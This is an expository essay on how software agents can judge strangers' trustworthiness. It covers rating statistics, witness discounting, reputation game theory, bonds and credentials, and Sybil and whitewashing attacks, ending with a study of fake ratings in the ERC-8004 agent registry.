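*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. An aircraft type might make about 1,000 test flights before certification, whereas the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million flights. A regulator cannot get enough evidence in advance to cover an aircraft type's whole lifetime, but it can require enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, and then use that experience to justify the next six months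 with a larger fleet. The manufacturer could likewise begin with contracts whose prices matter little. The reasoning is less safe for an agent, however, because an agent, unlike an aircraft, may have a reason to behave better while the stakes are low.

### Harm that nobody detects

The 3/n bound covers only failures that someone would have noticed. The manufacturer always notices late delivery but usually doesn't notice a leak, because it still has its contract after the agent has copied the prices. A competitor that obtains them may bid slightly lower next time and win the order. The manufacturer could have lost that order for many other reasons, and several other people and programs had access to the document. The agent still gets a good rating for delivering a good translation on time, so the job in which it leaked the prices raises the estimate of its reliability.

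If an agent leaks on a fraction *q* of jobs and customers detect each leak with probability *d*, the probability that a job produces a recorded leak is *q* × *d*. A clean record of *n* jobs limits this product to about 3/*n*, so the true leak rate could be as high as about 3/(*n* × *d*). For the 340 clean contracts, the bound is 0.9 per cent if customers detect every leak, 9 per cent if they detect one in ten, and 88 per cent if they detect one in a hundred. If customers cannot detect leaks, the record sets no limit on the leak rate, however long it is.

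*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases of a side effect doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Duration matters for ratings too, since customers usually leave them soon after delivery and a leak may cause damage months later.

Customers who leave no rating add to the uncertainty. *Missing data as data* compares a city in which 99 per cent of people report no burglary with one in which only 10 per cent do. Neither figure proves that there were no burglaries, but the first is much better evidence that they are rare. If only 340 of the translation agent's 3,400 customers left ratings, the purchasing agent should ask why the others didn't.

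A relying agent can sometimes raise the detection rate. The manufacturer might send the translation agent a contract with invented prices that appear nowhere else, and watch whether a competitor changes its bids in response. This would catch a leak only if someone visibly used the information, but a few such tests could be more informative than hundreds of ordinary ratings.

### Own experience and reports from others

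Suppose the manufacturer has used the translation agent five times, with four good results. Its own estimate is 5/7, or 0.71, with low confidence. In TRAVOS, a relying agent starts from its own experience and asks witnesses only if its confidence is below a set minimum. Teacy and colleagues reason that an agent with plenty of its own experience would gain little accuracy from others' opinions and would risk being misled by them.

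The logistics firm, which also uses the translation agent, reports 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones. The simplest way to combine the evidence is to add the counts, which gives 22 good and 3 bad, for an estimate of 23/27, or 0.85. If the firm is honest and judges by the same standard as the manufacturer, and the agent treats both clients the same way, this estimate is as reliable as if the manufacturer had seen all 25 jobs itself.

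But suppose the firm has given advice six times before, and three times it turned out to be wrong. Jøsang and Ismail discount such a witness by first converting each record into three shares that add up to one. Ries, Kangasharju and Mühlhäuser (2006), in *A Classification of Trust Systems*, set out the conversion:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

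The calculation then has four steps:

1. For the firm as a witness, with three good and three bad pieces of advice, belief is 3/8, or 0.375.
2. For the translation agent, according to the firm, belief is 18/22, or 0.818, and disbelief is 2/22, or 0.091.
3. The manufacturer multiplies both of these by 0.375, which gives a belief of 0.307 and a disbelief of 0.034. The remaining 0.659 is uncertainty.
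4. It converts the shares back into counts, using r = 2 × belief ÷ uncertainty and s = 2 × disbelief ÷ uncertainty. The result is 0.93 good jobs and 0.10 bad ones.

The firm's twenty jobs now count as about one. Adding them to the manufacturer's own five gives an estimate of 0.74, close to the 0.71 from the manufacturer's experience alone and well below the 0.85 from accepting the firm's account in full.

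If the manufacturer doubts a witness, it treats the witness's report as leaving more uncertainty about the translation agent, not as evidence against the agent. It ignores a known liar and doesn't assume the opposite of what the liar says. Discounting also limits the effect of exaggeration. If the firm claimed 18,000 good jobs and 2,000 bad ones, its report would still count as only about 1.2 jobs. Simply adding the counts doesn't limit exaggeration in this way. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, an estimate of 0.66 based on some 800 outcomes falls to 0.51 when one witness claims about 10,000 outcomes, half of them bad.

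The manufacturer still needs to know how reliable the firm's report is. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, the centre that collects the ratings weights each one by the reputation the rater has earned in its own transactions. A logistics firm that always delivers on time would therefore count as a good judge of translators, though it may not be one. Ries and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, that keeps trust in an agent's services separate from trust in its recommendations. The model also corrects for differences in standards, as when one agent's "very trustworthy" means the same as another's "trustworthy".

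In TRAVOS, an agent judges witnesses by their past accuracy. When the firm reports a high success rate, the purchasing agent checks how its own dealings turned out with agents for which the firm had previously reported similar rates. The less those outcomes matched the firm's reports, the closer it moves the new report towards the newcomer's state of no information.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 witnesses, and compared it with a version of the beta system that discards opinions far from the majority's. When half the witnesses lied, both methods were more accurate than guessing 0.5 for every provider, and TRAVOS improved as it accumulated interactions with each witness. When all the witnesses lied, both were less accurate than that guess, although TRAVOS was less inaccurate. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013)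 points out that when most raters are dishonest, a majority filter discards the honest opinions, which can make estimates worse.

The relying agent also needed time to learn which witnesses to believe. When half of them lied and the agent had only ten past interactions with each, adding their reports to its own experience temporarily made its estimates worse than using that experience alone. The problem disappeared with twenty interactions per witness. A relying agent new to a market most needs other agents' reports, but it has no such history to judge them by.

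## What gives a trusted agent a reason to keep behaving well?

A trusted agent has a reason to keep behaving well when it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. It might lose future customers, a deposit, a certificate or a lawsuit. The estimates in the previous section left out these losses because they treated the translation agent's probability of doing a job well as a fixed property that the ratings gradually reveal. But the agent's operator knows that customers read the ratings, and may keep customers' secrets for that reason alone.

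### Forecast and sanction

Ratings serve as a forecast when customers can use them to predict how an agent will behave, and as a sanction when the agent behaves better because a bad rating would lose it business. Suppose two translation agents have each handled 340 confidential contracts without a leak. The first cannot leak, because it runs on a machine that can only return the translation to the customer. The second belongs to an operator who works out before every contract whether selling the prices in it would be profitable, and so far it never has been. The beta formula gives both agents 99.7 per cent. If a competitor then offers a large sum for the prices in contract 341, the first agent's record is still a good forecast, but the second agent's record shows only that nobody had offered its operator enough before.

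*A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2013) lists the self-interest of agents among the fundamental assumptions behind the field's trust models. It treats the idea that an agent's properties help to predict its future behaviour as a simplifying assumption that only some models need. The two assumptions are in tension, since a self-interested agent will go on behaving as before only while that serves its interests.

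### How large a temptation a good name can resist

Suppose the translation agent does one job per period and earns a profit of π on each honest job. By cheating on a job it would gain G in total, including the customer's fee. Customers find out with probability q, and then nobody hires the agent again. The operator values money that arrives one period later at δ times its value today. This δ lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for an impatient operator or one whose business may soon end anyway. An agent that stays honest for ever is worth

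V = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π ÷ (1 − δ)

The operator compares two amounts:

- If the agent does the current job honestly, it earns π now and keeps a business worth δV today.
- If the agent cheats once, it gains G now and keeps that business only with probability 1 − q, so the total is G + (1 − q)δV.

Honesty pays if π + δV is at least G + (1 − q)δV, which simplifies to

G − π ≤ qδV

The left side is the extra gain from cheating and the right side is the expected loss. The same condition would apply to an agent that could gain G on every job and planned to cheat until somebody caught it.

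With π = $10 and δ = 0.95, V is $200 and δV is $190. If customers always detect cheating, the agent resists cheating for any gain up to $200. If they detect it half the time, the limit is $105.

This condition doesn't include the number of past jobs. An agent with 34,000 clean jobs has the same limit as one with 340 if both expect the same future income, and both would cheat on a contract whose prices would sell for $1,000. A long record may still bring in better-paid work, which raises π, and it is some evidence that the operator isn't making this calculation.

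The limit depends heavily on δ. At 0.999, V is $10,000, and the agent would resist the $1,000 even if customers detected only half of all cheating. The limit also depends on how quickly customers discover the cheating. Suppose δ is 0.95 again and customers always discover cheating, but only after ten jobs. The agent can then cheat ten times before it loses its business, and the largest gain per job that it resists falls from $200 to about $25.

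The agent's reason to behave well also depends on how customers choose sellers. Suppose twenty customers take turns, so that each returns every twentieth period, and each always notices when the agent has cheated it. If customers pick sellers at random, cheating costs the agent nothing, and it will cheat for any gain above its ordinary $10. If each customer avoids only the sellers that have cheated it personally, the agent loses one-twentieth of its trade, starting twenty periods later. That loss is worth $5.60 today, so the agent will cheat only for a gain above $15.60. If customers share their ratings and all of them leave, the gain must exceed $200. Besides improving each customer's estimate, sharing ratings therefore gives the agent a much stronger reason not to cheat. Rasmusson and Jansson had this kind of social control in mind when they wrote of soft security.

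A rule for choosing whom to deal with can also make the sanction too uneven. Yu and colleagues report a consensus that a relying agent should always choose the counterpart with the highest reputation for the task. If every customer did so, the top seller would have a lot to lose. The second-ranked seller would have little trade to lose, so a customer that turned to it because the first was busy would have little protection.

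### Bonds, revocation and liability

The manufacturer can add to what the agent would lose. Suppose the operator deposits a bond B with a neutral party and forfeits it if customers catch the agent cheating. Honesty then pays if

G − π ≤ q(δV + B)

For a contract worth cheating on for $1,000, with q = 0.5, the bond must satisfy 990 ≤ 0.5 × (190 + B), so B must be at least $1,790. Other detection rates give very different amounts:

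| Probability of detection | Largest gain resisted without a bond | Bond needed for a gain of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 | $800 |
| 50% | $105 | $1,790 |
| 10% | $29 | $9,710 |
| 1% | $12 | $98,810 |

Late delivery belongs near the top of this table and a leak of prices near the bottom, so a bond is cheapest where ratings already work fairly well. The manufacturer may do better to spend its money on detection when customers rarely notice the harm, for instance on the test contracts with invented prices described earlier.

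Bonds also cost honest agents money. If the deposit earns no interest, locking up $1,790 for one period costs an operator with δ = 0.95 about $90, nine times its profit on a job. An account that pays interest removes most of that cost. False accusations are harder to deal with. If 1 per cent of honest jobs ended in forfeiture by mistake, the expected loss would be $17.90 per job, more than the profit, and honest operators would stop offering the service. Whoever decides on forfeiture therefore needs good evidence and should not be the customer, who might gain from a false claim.

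Revocation works the same way, so a credential can provide an incentive as well as information. Suppose the translation agent earns $10 a job with its deletion certificate but could earn only $4 a job without it, by translating brochures. Revocation would cost it $6 on every later job, a loss worth $114 today. With q = 0.5, this threat alone outweighs a gain of up to $67 from misbehaving. The auditor may also raise q, because it can inspect server logs that customers never see. But revocation deters misbehavior only if the auditor acts on what it finds and relying agents check that the certificate is still valid. An auditor paid by the operator has some reason to overlook violations.

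Legal liability replaces the bond with damages. The operator doesn't have to lock up money in advance, which makes liability cheaper for honest firms. But a court can't collect more than the operator owns. Suppose a small operator has $500 in assets, apart from the value of its future business. Whether the contract sets damages at $5,000 or $50,000, the operator can pay only $500. With q = 0.5, it would resist a gain of up to $355, so the manufacturer's $1,000 contract would still be unsafe. Here q must be the probability that the manufacturer wins its case, which is lower than the probability that it suspects a leak.

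### When a costly credential separates good agents from bad

Some credentials are informative because they are harder for some people to obtain than for others. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered workers who know their own productivity and employers who don't. In the standard version of his model, education teaches nothing useful, but employers can still use it to identify productive workers if it takes less productive workers more effort or time. Employers can then set an education requirement that only productive workers find worth meeting for the higher wage. If meeting it took everyone the same effort and time, either everyone or no one would do so, and employers would learn nothing.

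For the deletion certificate, the condition has two parts:

- An honest operator's cost of getting the certificate is no more than what it gains from holding it.
- A dishonest operator's cost is more than what it gains.

In Spence's case both kinds of worker want the same wage, but a dishonest operator may want the certificate more than an honest one does. Suppose the certificate brings an honest operator $300 a year in extra work and a leaking operator $800, because the leaking operator also sells the prices. An audit that costs everyone $100 attracts both. Raising the fee to $400 makes matters worse, since only the leaking operator would pay it.

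The audit has to cost a leaking operator more than an honest one. If an honest operator can pass by showing its ordinary systems, at a total cost of $150, but a leaking one would have to spend $900 on a convincing sham, only the honest one will apply. A penalty can have the same effect. If a leaking operator faces a 10 per cent risk of an $8,000 fine on top of the $100 fee, its expected cost is also $900. If somebody sells a tool that cuts the cost of a sham to $400, and there is no such fine, both kinds of operator will hold the certificate, and it will no longer show which are honest.

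Money already spent on a credential does not deter later cheating, because the operator won't get it back either way. Spence's condition sorts agents when they apply for the credential, and the threat of revocation gives them a reason to keep behaving well afterwards.

### What game theorists have proved about reputation

The honesty condition assumes that there is always another job. If everyone knows that job 100 is the last, the agent has nothing to lose on it and will cheat if cheating pays. Customers expect this, so nobody offers job 100, whatever the agent did on job 99. The agent therefore has no reason to be honest on job 99 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier job, back to the first.

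Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the agent stops this unravelling. They used the economist Reinhard Selten's example of a monopolist that faces a known number of possible competitors in turn. The reputation at stake is for toughness. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if the monopolist fights, with b between 0 and 1. The monopolist gets a (more than 1) if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way and −1 if it fights. Without any doubt about the monopolist, it would give way to the last competitor because fighting costs it money, and by the argument above it would give way to all of them.

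Kreps and Wilson then supposed that competitors see a small probability p that the monopolist prefers to fight. An ordinary monopolist now has a reason to fight too, because giving way once would prove that it is ordinary and encourage later competitors to enter. In the equilibrium they found, a competitor with n stages left, including its own, stays out if p is greater than bⁿ. With b = 1/2 and p = 1/1,000, competitors stay out as long as at least ten stages remain, since (1/2)¹⁰ is 1/1,024, regardless of how many stages the whole game has.

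Near the end the reputation becomes doubtful. With p = 1/10 and b = 1/2 again, and three stages left, the competitor enters because 1/10 is less than 1/8. An ordinary monopolist then fights with probability 1/3, so the overall probability of a fight is 1/10 + 9/10 × 1/3 = 4/10. If the next competitor sees a fight, it raises its estimate of the probability that the monopolist prefers fighting from 1/10 to 1/4, which makes it indifferent between entering and staying out.

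As with the honesty condition, the result holds only if the monopolist is patient enough. If an ordinary monopolist discounts each later stage by a factor below 1/(a + 1), it gives way at the first entry. Fighting costs 1 now, and the future gain would be worth less than 1 even if every later competitor stayed out forever.

Wolitzky's lecture notes, *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (2024), report that the same idea supports cooperation. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma of known length cooperate until the last few rounds if each sees a small chance that the other is committed to "tit for tat", copying its opponent's last move. The main objection, according to Wolitzky, is that the prediction depends on which unusual type of player people suspect. For example, a small chance that the monopolist always gives way would change nothing.

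*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) largely answered this objection for an agent that meets an endless series of customers, each of whom plays once. A game from later work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson fits the translation agent. The agent chooses careful or careless work and the customer chooses premium or basic service, each without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists the agent's payoff first.

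| | Customer buys premium | Customer buys basic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works carefully | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Agent works carelessly | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Careless work earns the agent 1 more than careful work whatever the customer buys, so in a single game the agent is careless, the customer buys basic, and both get 1. If the agent could publicly commit to careful work, customers would buy premium and it would get 2. Levine and Fudenberg call the fixed action an agent would most like to commit to its Stackelberg strategy. They proved that if customers give any positive probability to the agent being one that always plays this strategy, a sufficiently patient agent earns nearly the commitment payoff, here 2, in every Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever other types of agent the customers think they might be facing.

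Wolitzky's proof limits how many customers can remain unconvinced. A customer buys basic only if it thinks careful work is no more likely than careless work. If the agent then works carefully and everyone sees it, the probability that it is the committed kind at least doubles, by Bayes' theorem. Starting from 1/1,000, this can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the probability above 1. An agent that always works carefully therefore loses at most nine premium sales. In the worst case these are the first nine, and its average discounted payoff is 2δ⁹, or 1.26 for δ = 0.95 and 1.83 for δ = 0.99. The agent's equilibrium payoff can't be lower than this, because it can always choose to work carefully.

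The theorem concerns the agent's payoff, and Wolitzky points out that it doesn't imply careful work in every period. The proof also needs customers to see what the agent does. If the manufacturer refuses to hire the translation agent, nobody learns how it would have treated the contract. Customers therefore can't distinguish a trustworthy newcomer from an untrustworthy one if nobody hires either. Levine and Fudenberg say that their result needs modification when the players don't move simultaneously, because different strategies may look the same to an observer.

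### Why a reputation may fade

Customers usually see only the outcome of a job, which depends partly on luck. Suppose careful work in the game above produces a good translation 90 per cent of the time and careless work 60 per cent of the time. The lower bound of nearly 2 still holds for a patient agent, according to a later theorem by Fudenberg and Levine. But *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that the agent's reputation does not last. If the agent is in fact free to choose how carefully it works, then in any Nash equilibrium the probability that customers assign to its being committed to careful work eventually falls to zero.

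Their theorem has three main conditions. Every outcome must be possible whatever the agent does, the frequencies of outcomes must reveal the agent's behaviour in the long run, and the behaviour it is known for must not be in its interest in a single game. The third condition makes a reputation valuable.

A single lapse does little damage to a strong reputation. Suppose customers are 99.9 per cent sure that the agent is committed, and believe that an uncommitted one would always be careless. One bad translation lowers their confidence only to 99.6 per cent, and they keep buying premium translations. The agent can therefore save effort now and then and lose almost nothing. But over many jobs the lapses show up statistically, and about 22 careless jobs would on average bring confidence down to 50 per cent. If customers could see the agent's effort directly, a single lapse would expose it as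 uncommitted, and Cripps and colleagues note that a reputation can then last for ever.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose customers never stopped believing that the agent might be committed. Then they could not be learning from outcomes whether the agent was committed or uncommitted, so they would have to expect careful work from both kinds and would always buy premium. Knowing this, an uncommitted agent would be careless, and customers could then use outcomes to tell the two kinds apart after all.

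This is compatible with the high payoff because a discounting agent's average payoff depends mostly on early jobs. Later customers bear the loss, and the theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins. The purchasing agent therefore has reason to check how an old and respected agent has done lately, even if its overall record is excellent.

Wolitzky describes two ways in which later researchers restored lasting reputations. In one, there is a small constant chance that a newly drawn agent takes over under the same name. Customers therefore never become certain what kind of agent they face, so recent outcomes continue to influence them and the agent keeps its incentive to behave well. In the other, customers see only a limited stretch of the past, which produces cycles. Trust grows slowly after each betrayal, and the agent exploits its customers again as soon as the last betrayal has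 dropped out of view and its visible record is clean.

### Whose future is at stake?

All these models assume that whoever decides how to treat a customer also bears the later loss. When customers leave, the translation program loses nothing but its operator loses income, so the operator has the lasting interest, if anyone does. But an employee of the operator who sells the prices and then resigns keeps the money, while the operator loses the customers.

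The operator's stake in the service may also be short-lived. If there is a 10 per cent chance each period that it will close the service, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855. Even with certain detection, the agent then resists misbehaving only for gains of up to about $69, instead of $200. The loss from exclusion is even smaller if the operator can easily return under a new name.

A name that outlives the people behind it can give them a reason to behave well even when they are about to leave. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary of an essay on corporate culture by David Kreps, credits him with separating a market identity from the person or firm that holds it. An owner about to retire has no future jobs to protect, but still has a reason to keep the firm's reputation good if the name can be sold. For this to work, customers must be able to learn of the seller's past misconduct under that name, or the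 sale price will not reflect it.

An operator that runs ten translation agents under one name also has more to lose than an operator that gives each agent its own name. If one leak drove away the customers of all ten, the operator would lose $1,900 instead of $190. The expected loss would then be $1,140 at q = 0.6, which is more than a single gain of $1,000, but only $950 at q = 0.5. The shared name gives no extra protection against an operator that cheats through all ten agents at once, because its gain also grows tenfold.

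Many failures are accidents, which a sanction can reduce only by getting the operator to take more care beforehand. Suppose the translation agent leaks 2 per cent of contracts by mistake, and checks costing $3 a job would reduce this to 0.5 per cent. With q = 0.5 and no bond, each leak costs the operator about $95 in expected future business. The checks would save it only $1.43 a job, so it skips them. With the $1,790 bond, each leak costs it an expected $990. Without checks, its expected loss from leaks would be nearly $20 on a job that earns $10, so it will either pay for the checks or turn the contract down.

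## How can an untrustworthy agent obtain good credentials or a good record?

An untrustworthy agent can obtain a good record by inventing customers, paying real ones for praise, buying an established name, or dropping its old name and starting again under a new one. It can obtain a good credential by finding a careless or corrupt issuer, stealing a key, or borrowing someone else's credential. Faking a record usually takes no special access, but each false rating helps only a little. Although a false credential is harder to get, a single one can give the agent every permission that a policy attaches to it.

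### One owner with many names

Suppose the translation agent has done two good jobs and six bad ones, so the beta formula rates it at 0.3. Its operator opens forty customer accounts and leaves a good rating from each. The estimate rises to 43/50, or 0.86, about the same as for an honest agent with 18 good jobs and 2 bad ones. The forty accounts are Sybil identities, which appear to be independent customers but are all controlled by one party.

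Discounting doubtful witnesses limits how much any one witness's report counts. In the earlier example, the logistics firm's report counted as about 1.2 jobs even when the firm claimed 20,000. But an attacker can spread its claims over a hundred witnesses of the same standing, which together count as about 120 jobs. Witnesses with no history count for nothing in that scheme, so the attacker first has to give each one a history of accurate advice. It can do this by having them rate agents whose quality everybody already knows.

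Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that one party can always pose as many in a large network without a central authority, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One of these is that all parties have similar resources. For example, a system could require every identity to solve a computing puzzle at the same moment, but a party with a hundred times the usual computing power could answer for a hundred identities.

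A central authority can stop one party from posing as many by giving each party exactly one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities completely, but notes that Douceur offers no way to make sure nobody gets two. In practice someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive. Some markets already check identities for other reasons. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) notes that in regulated finance a software agent needs an account and the agent's owner must pass identity checks, while on open blockchains programs can already trade through their own accounts.

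### Leaving a bad name behind

An agent with a bad record can also return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much this harms honest newcomers. In its model, each participant meets a random partner in every period. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and its partner gets −1. After each period, a fraction α of the participants leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done so far.

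If names were permanent, participants could simply cheat anyone who had cheated in the previous period, and this threat would keep nearly everyone honest. When new names are free, a participant can cheat, gain 1, and come back as a newcomer. The threat then works only if newcomers do worse than established participants. Friedman and Resnick therefore let established participants cheat newcomers with some probability q, while newcomers must cooperate. For a large population in which nobody makes mistakes, one can find the necessary q as follows:

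1. A newcomer meets an established participant with probability 1 − α. With probability q it then gets −1 instead of 1, so its expected loss is 2q(1 − α).
2. An established participant meets a newcomer with probability α and gains an extra 1 with probability q. An old name is therefore worth 2q(1 − α) + qα = q(2 − α) more than a new one in the next period.
3. A participant is still there in the next period with probability 1 − α. To cancel the gain of 1 from cheating, (1 − α) × q(2 − α) must be at least 1, so the smallest sufficient q is 1 ÷ ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

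Each time an established participant cheats a newcomer, their combined payoff falls from 2 to 1. The average loss per participant is α(1 − α)q, which equals α ÷ (2 − α). With α = 0.1, participants stay for ten periods on average, q is about 0.58, and the average loss is about 5 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Newcomers lose far more, since part of what they lose goes to established participants. Their expected payoff in the first period is about −0.05 instead of 1.

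Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement sustains much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers until they build a good record. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating whenever anyone cheated, nobody would want to cheat, but one mistake would end all cooperation. An honest new translation agent may therefore have to accept low prices or trivial jobs for a while, because customers can't distinguish it from an agent that has just abandoned a bad record.

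An entry fee for each new name would also discourage whitewashing, and newcomers who paid it could expect fair treatment immediately. But the fee has to be high enough to deter rich participants. In Friedman and Resnick's example, the rich value money only a hundredth as much as the poor do, so a fee that deters the rich keeps the poor out.

### Buying praise and buying a name

Praise can be dishonest even when every rater is a different person. Two operators can agree to praise each other's agents, as two of the sellers in the fake painting case did. An operator can also pay a real customer to stay silent. Friedman and Resnick report that one eBay buyer whose order went wrong received a cheque for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. They add that other users seemed to hold back criticism for fear the seller would criticise them in return.

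A dishonest operator can skip all this by buying a name that already has a good record. The economist Steven Tadelis studied this trade in two models that Friedman and Resnick summarise. In one, names can pass from more skilled owners to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the other, owners have a reason to behave well until they leave because they may be able to sell the name privately, much as in Kreps's argument about the retiring owner.

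The buyer who will pay the most for an agent's name may be the one who plans to misuse it. With the earlier figures, an honest buyer who expects to earn $10 a job would pay at most $200 for the translation agent's name. A buyer who plans to sell the prices in the first confidential contract for $1,000 could pay several times as much. If the sale is private, the manufacturer sees 340 ratings and has no sign that they describe someone else's work.

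### Careless issuers, stolen keys and borrowed credentials

An operator that wants a false credential can choose where to apply, so the relying agent's protection depends on the most careless issuer it accepts. Suppose the manufacturer accepts twenty auditors, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to certify anyone who pays. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the twenty is corrupt is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the manufacturer requires certificates from two auditors, a dishonest operator needs two corrupt ones, and the probability that there are at least two is about 6 per cent. The second certificate helps much less if one auditor copies the other's findings.

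A thief does the most damage by gaining control of an issuer's key. This happened to DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates browsers used to check that a website was genuine. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used the company's own systems to issue certificates for websites whose owners had never requested them, including google.com. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found 531 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the public. For weeks, someone used that certificate to impersonate Google, almost entirely to people in Iran, and Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses that were exposed to it.

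The signature on the false Google certificate was valid, so checking it more carefully would not have revealed the fraud. The fraud was discovered in late August because Google's Chrome browser had its own list of keys for Google's websites and warned a user in Iran about the mismatch. Browser makers then stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates. This also hurt honest websites that had bought them, including some of the Dutch government's, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

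An untrustworthy agent can use a credential with its holder's consent. A certified operator can accept the manufacturer's contract and secretly pass it to a cheaper, uncertified agent, or it can sign another operator's requests for a fee without handing over its key. The signature is valid in both cases. The main deterrent is that the lender may lose its own certificate if the auditor finds out. An operator can also rent out an account with good ratings, though it risks the account's reputation.

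A false credential gives a dishonest agent a greater immediate benefit than a false rating does, and it can harm everyone who accepts the issuer's credentials. But revoking it can end the fraud just as quickly, at least for agents that check whether credentials have been revoked. False ratings stay in the average until someone identifies each one.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for helping AI agents find and assess strangers without a company in charge. It uses blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together, and divides the task among three registries:

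- The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can sell or give away. The token can point to a file that describes the agent and lists its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings of the agents. Anyone with a blockchain account can submit one for a small fee, except the agent's owner and the owner's authorised operators.
- The Validation Registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work.

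*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every entry in the Identity and Reputation Registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch to 13 May 2026. The registries launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the other two chains in early February. The study could not cover the Validation Registry because it was not yet running on any of the three chains' main networks.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
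|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged as Sybil | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

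The study's summary calls the services in the second row "live", but the count covers services that an agent's file declares, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. Many of the other registrations are placeholders, and 53 per cent of those on Ethereum never pointed to a file.

Each cost in the table is the fee for one rating. Where scores appear to run from 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needs only one more rating of 100 to pass 90. If the registry limits ratings to that range, a longer record gives some protection, because an agent with *n* ratings that average *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*) ÷ 10 perfect ratings to reach 90. If the translation agent's 340 ratings averaged 85, its operator would have to add 170 perfect ratings, which would cost about 46 cents on Base.

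The registry doesn't limit ratings to 100 or to any other normal scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and the study calculates that one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average down to zero. Some users also enter quantities that aren't opinions. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were labelled as revenues. The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other services to rate the reviewers, rather than a plain average of all ratings to serve as a reputation. The study found no such layer in place.

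The sums at stake were still small. Among agents on Base to which the study could attribute payments, the median amount received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is 259 times the cost of the rating, but it is hardly worth an attacker's time. The low cost of fraud will matter more if agents start to handle valuable contracts because of these scores.

### How certain is the Sybil count?

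The study inferred which reviewers were under common control by tracing how their accounts were funded. A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can pay the fee for a rating. For each reviewer, the study found the account that first sent it currency, then the account that first funded that one, and so on back to the start. It flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source as a suspected coordinated group, and it linked groups across the three chains when the same account had funded them.

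Two people can share a source of funds without knowing each other. A currency exchange may send customers their first coins from one large account, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The study did not count programs on the blockchain as funders, but it describes no similar exclusion for exchanges' accounts and gives no error rate. It also misses an attacker who funds each account from a different source. The true share of Sybil reviewers could therefore be lower or higher than the table shows.

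For some groups, the evidence is stronger than shared funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded twenty reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. On Base, one operator used a program to fund eighty accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more. The rule for flagging reviewers does not count programs as funders, so the study traced this group separately.

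Coordination also doesn't imply that an agent's operator paid for praise. Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the flagged ratings were bought praise. But it rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. The flagged ratings on Base also covered 98.5 per cent of the rated agents that had no registration file, and few operators would pay to promote an empty placeholder. Automated scripts that rate agents in bulk are a better explanation for those ratings. The figures are good evidence that most of the flagged ratings did not come from independent customers, but weaker evidence about who arranged them or why.

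### Can credentials repair a reputation system?

Requiring each reviewer to present a credential, a common proposal for making ratings trustworthy, can limit each person to one identity but doesn't ensure that the ratings are honest. Friedman and Resnick proposed identifiers that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person in a given market. The identifier doesn't reveal the person's real name, and a cryptographic method can reduce how much the intermediary learns. Someone who cheats can't return with a second identifier of this kind, so newcomers are no longer penalized for other people's whitewashing. The proof assumes that everyone can see what each participant did, and Friedman and Resnick explicitly set aside whether participants report it honestly.

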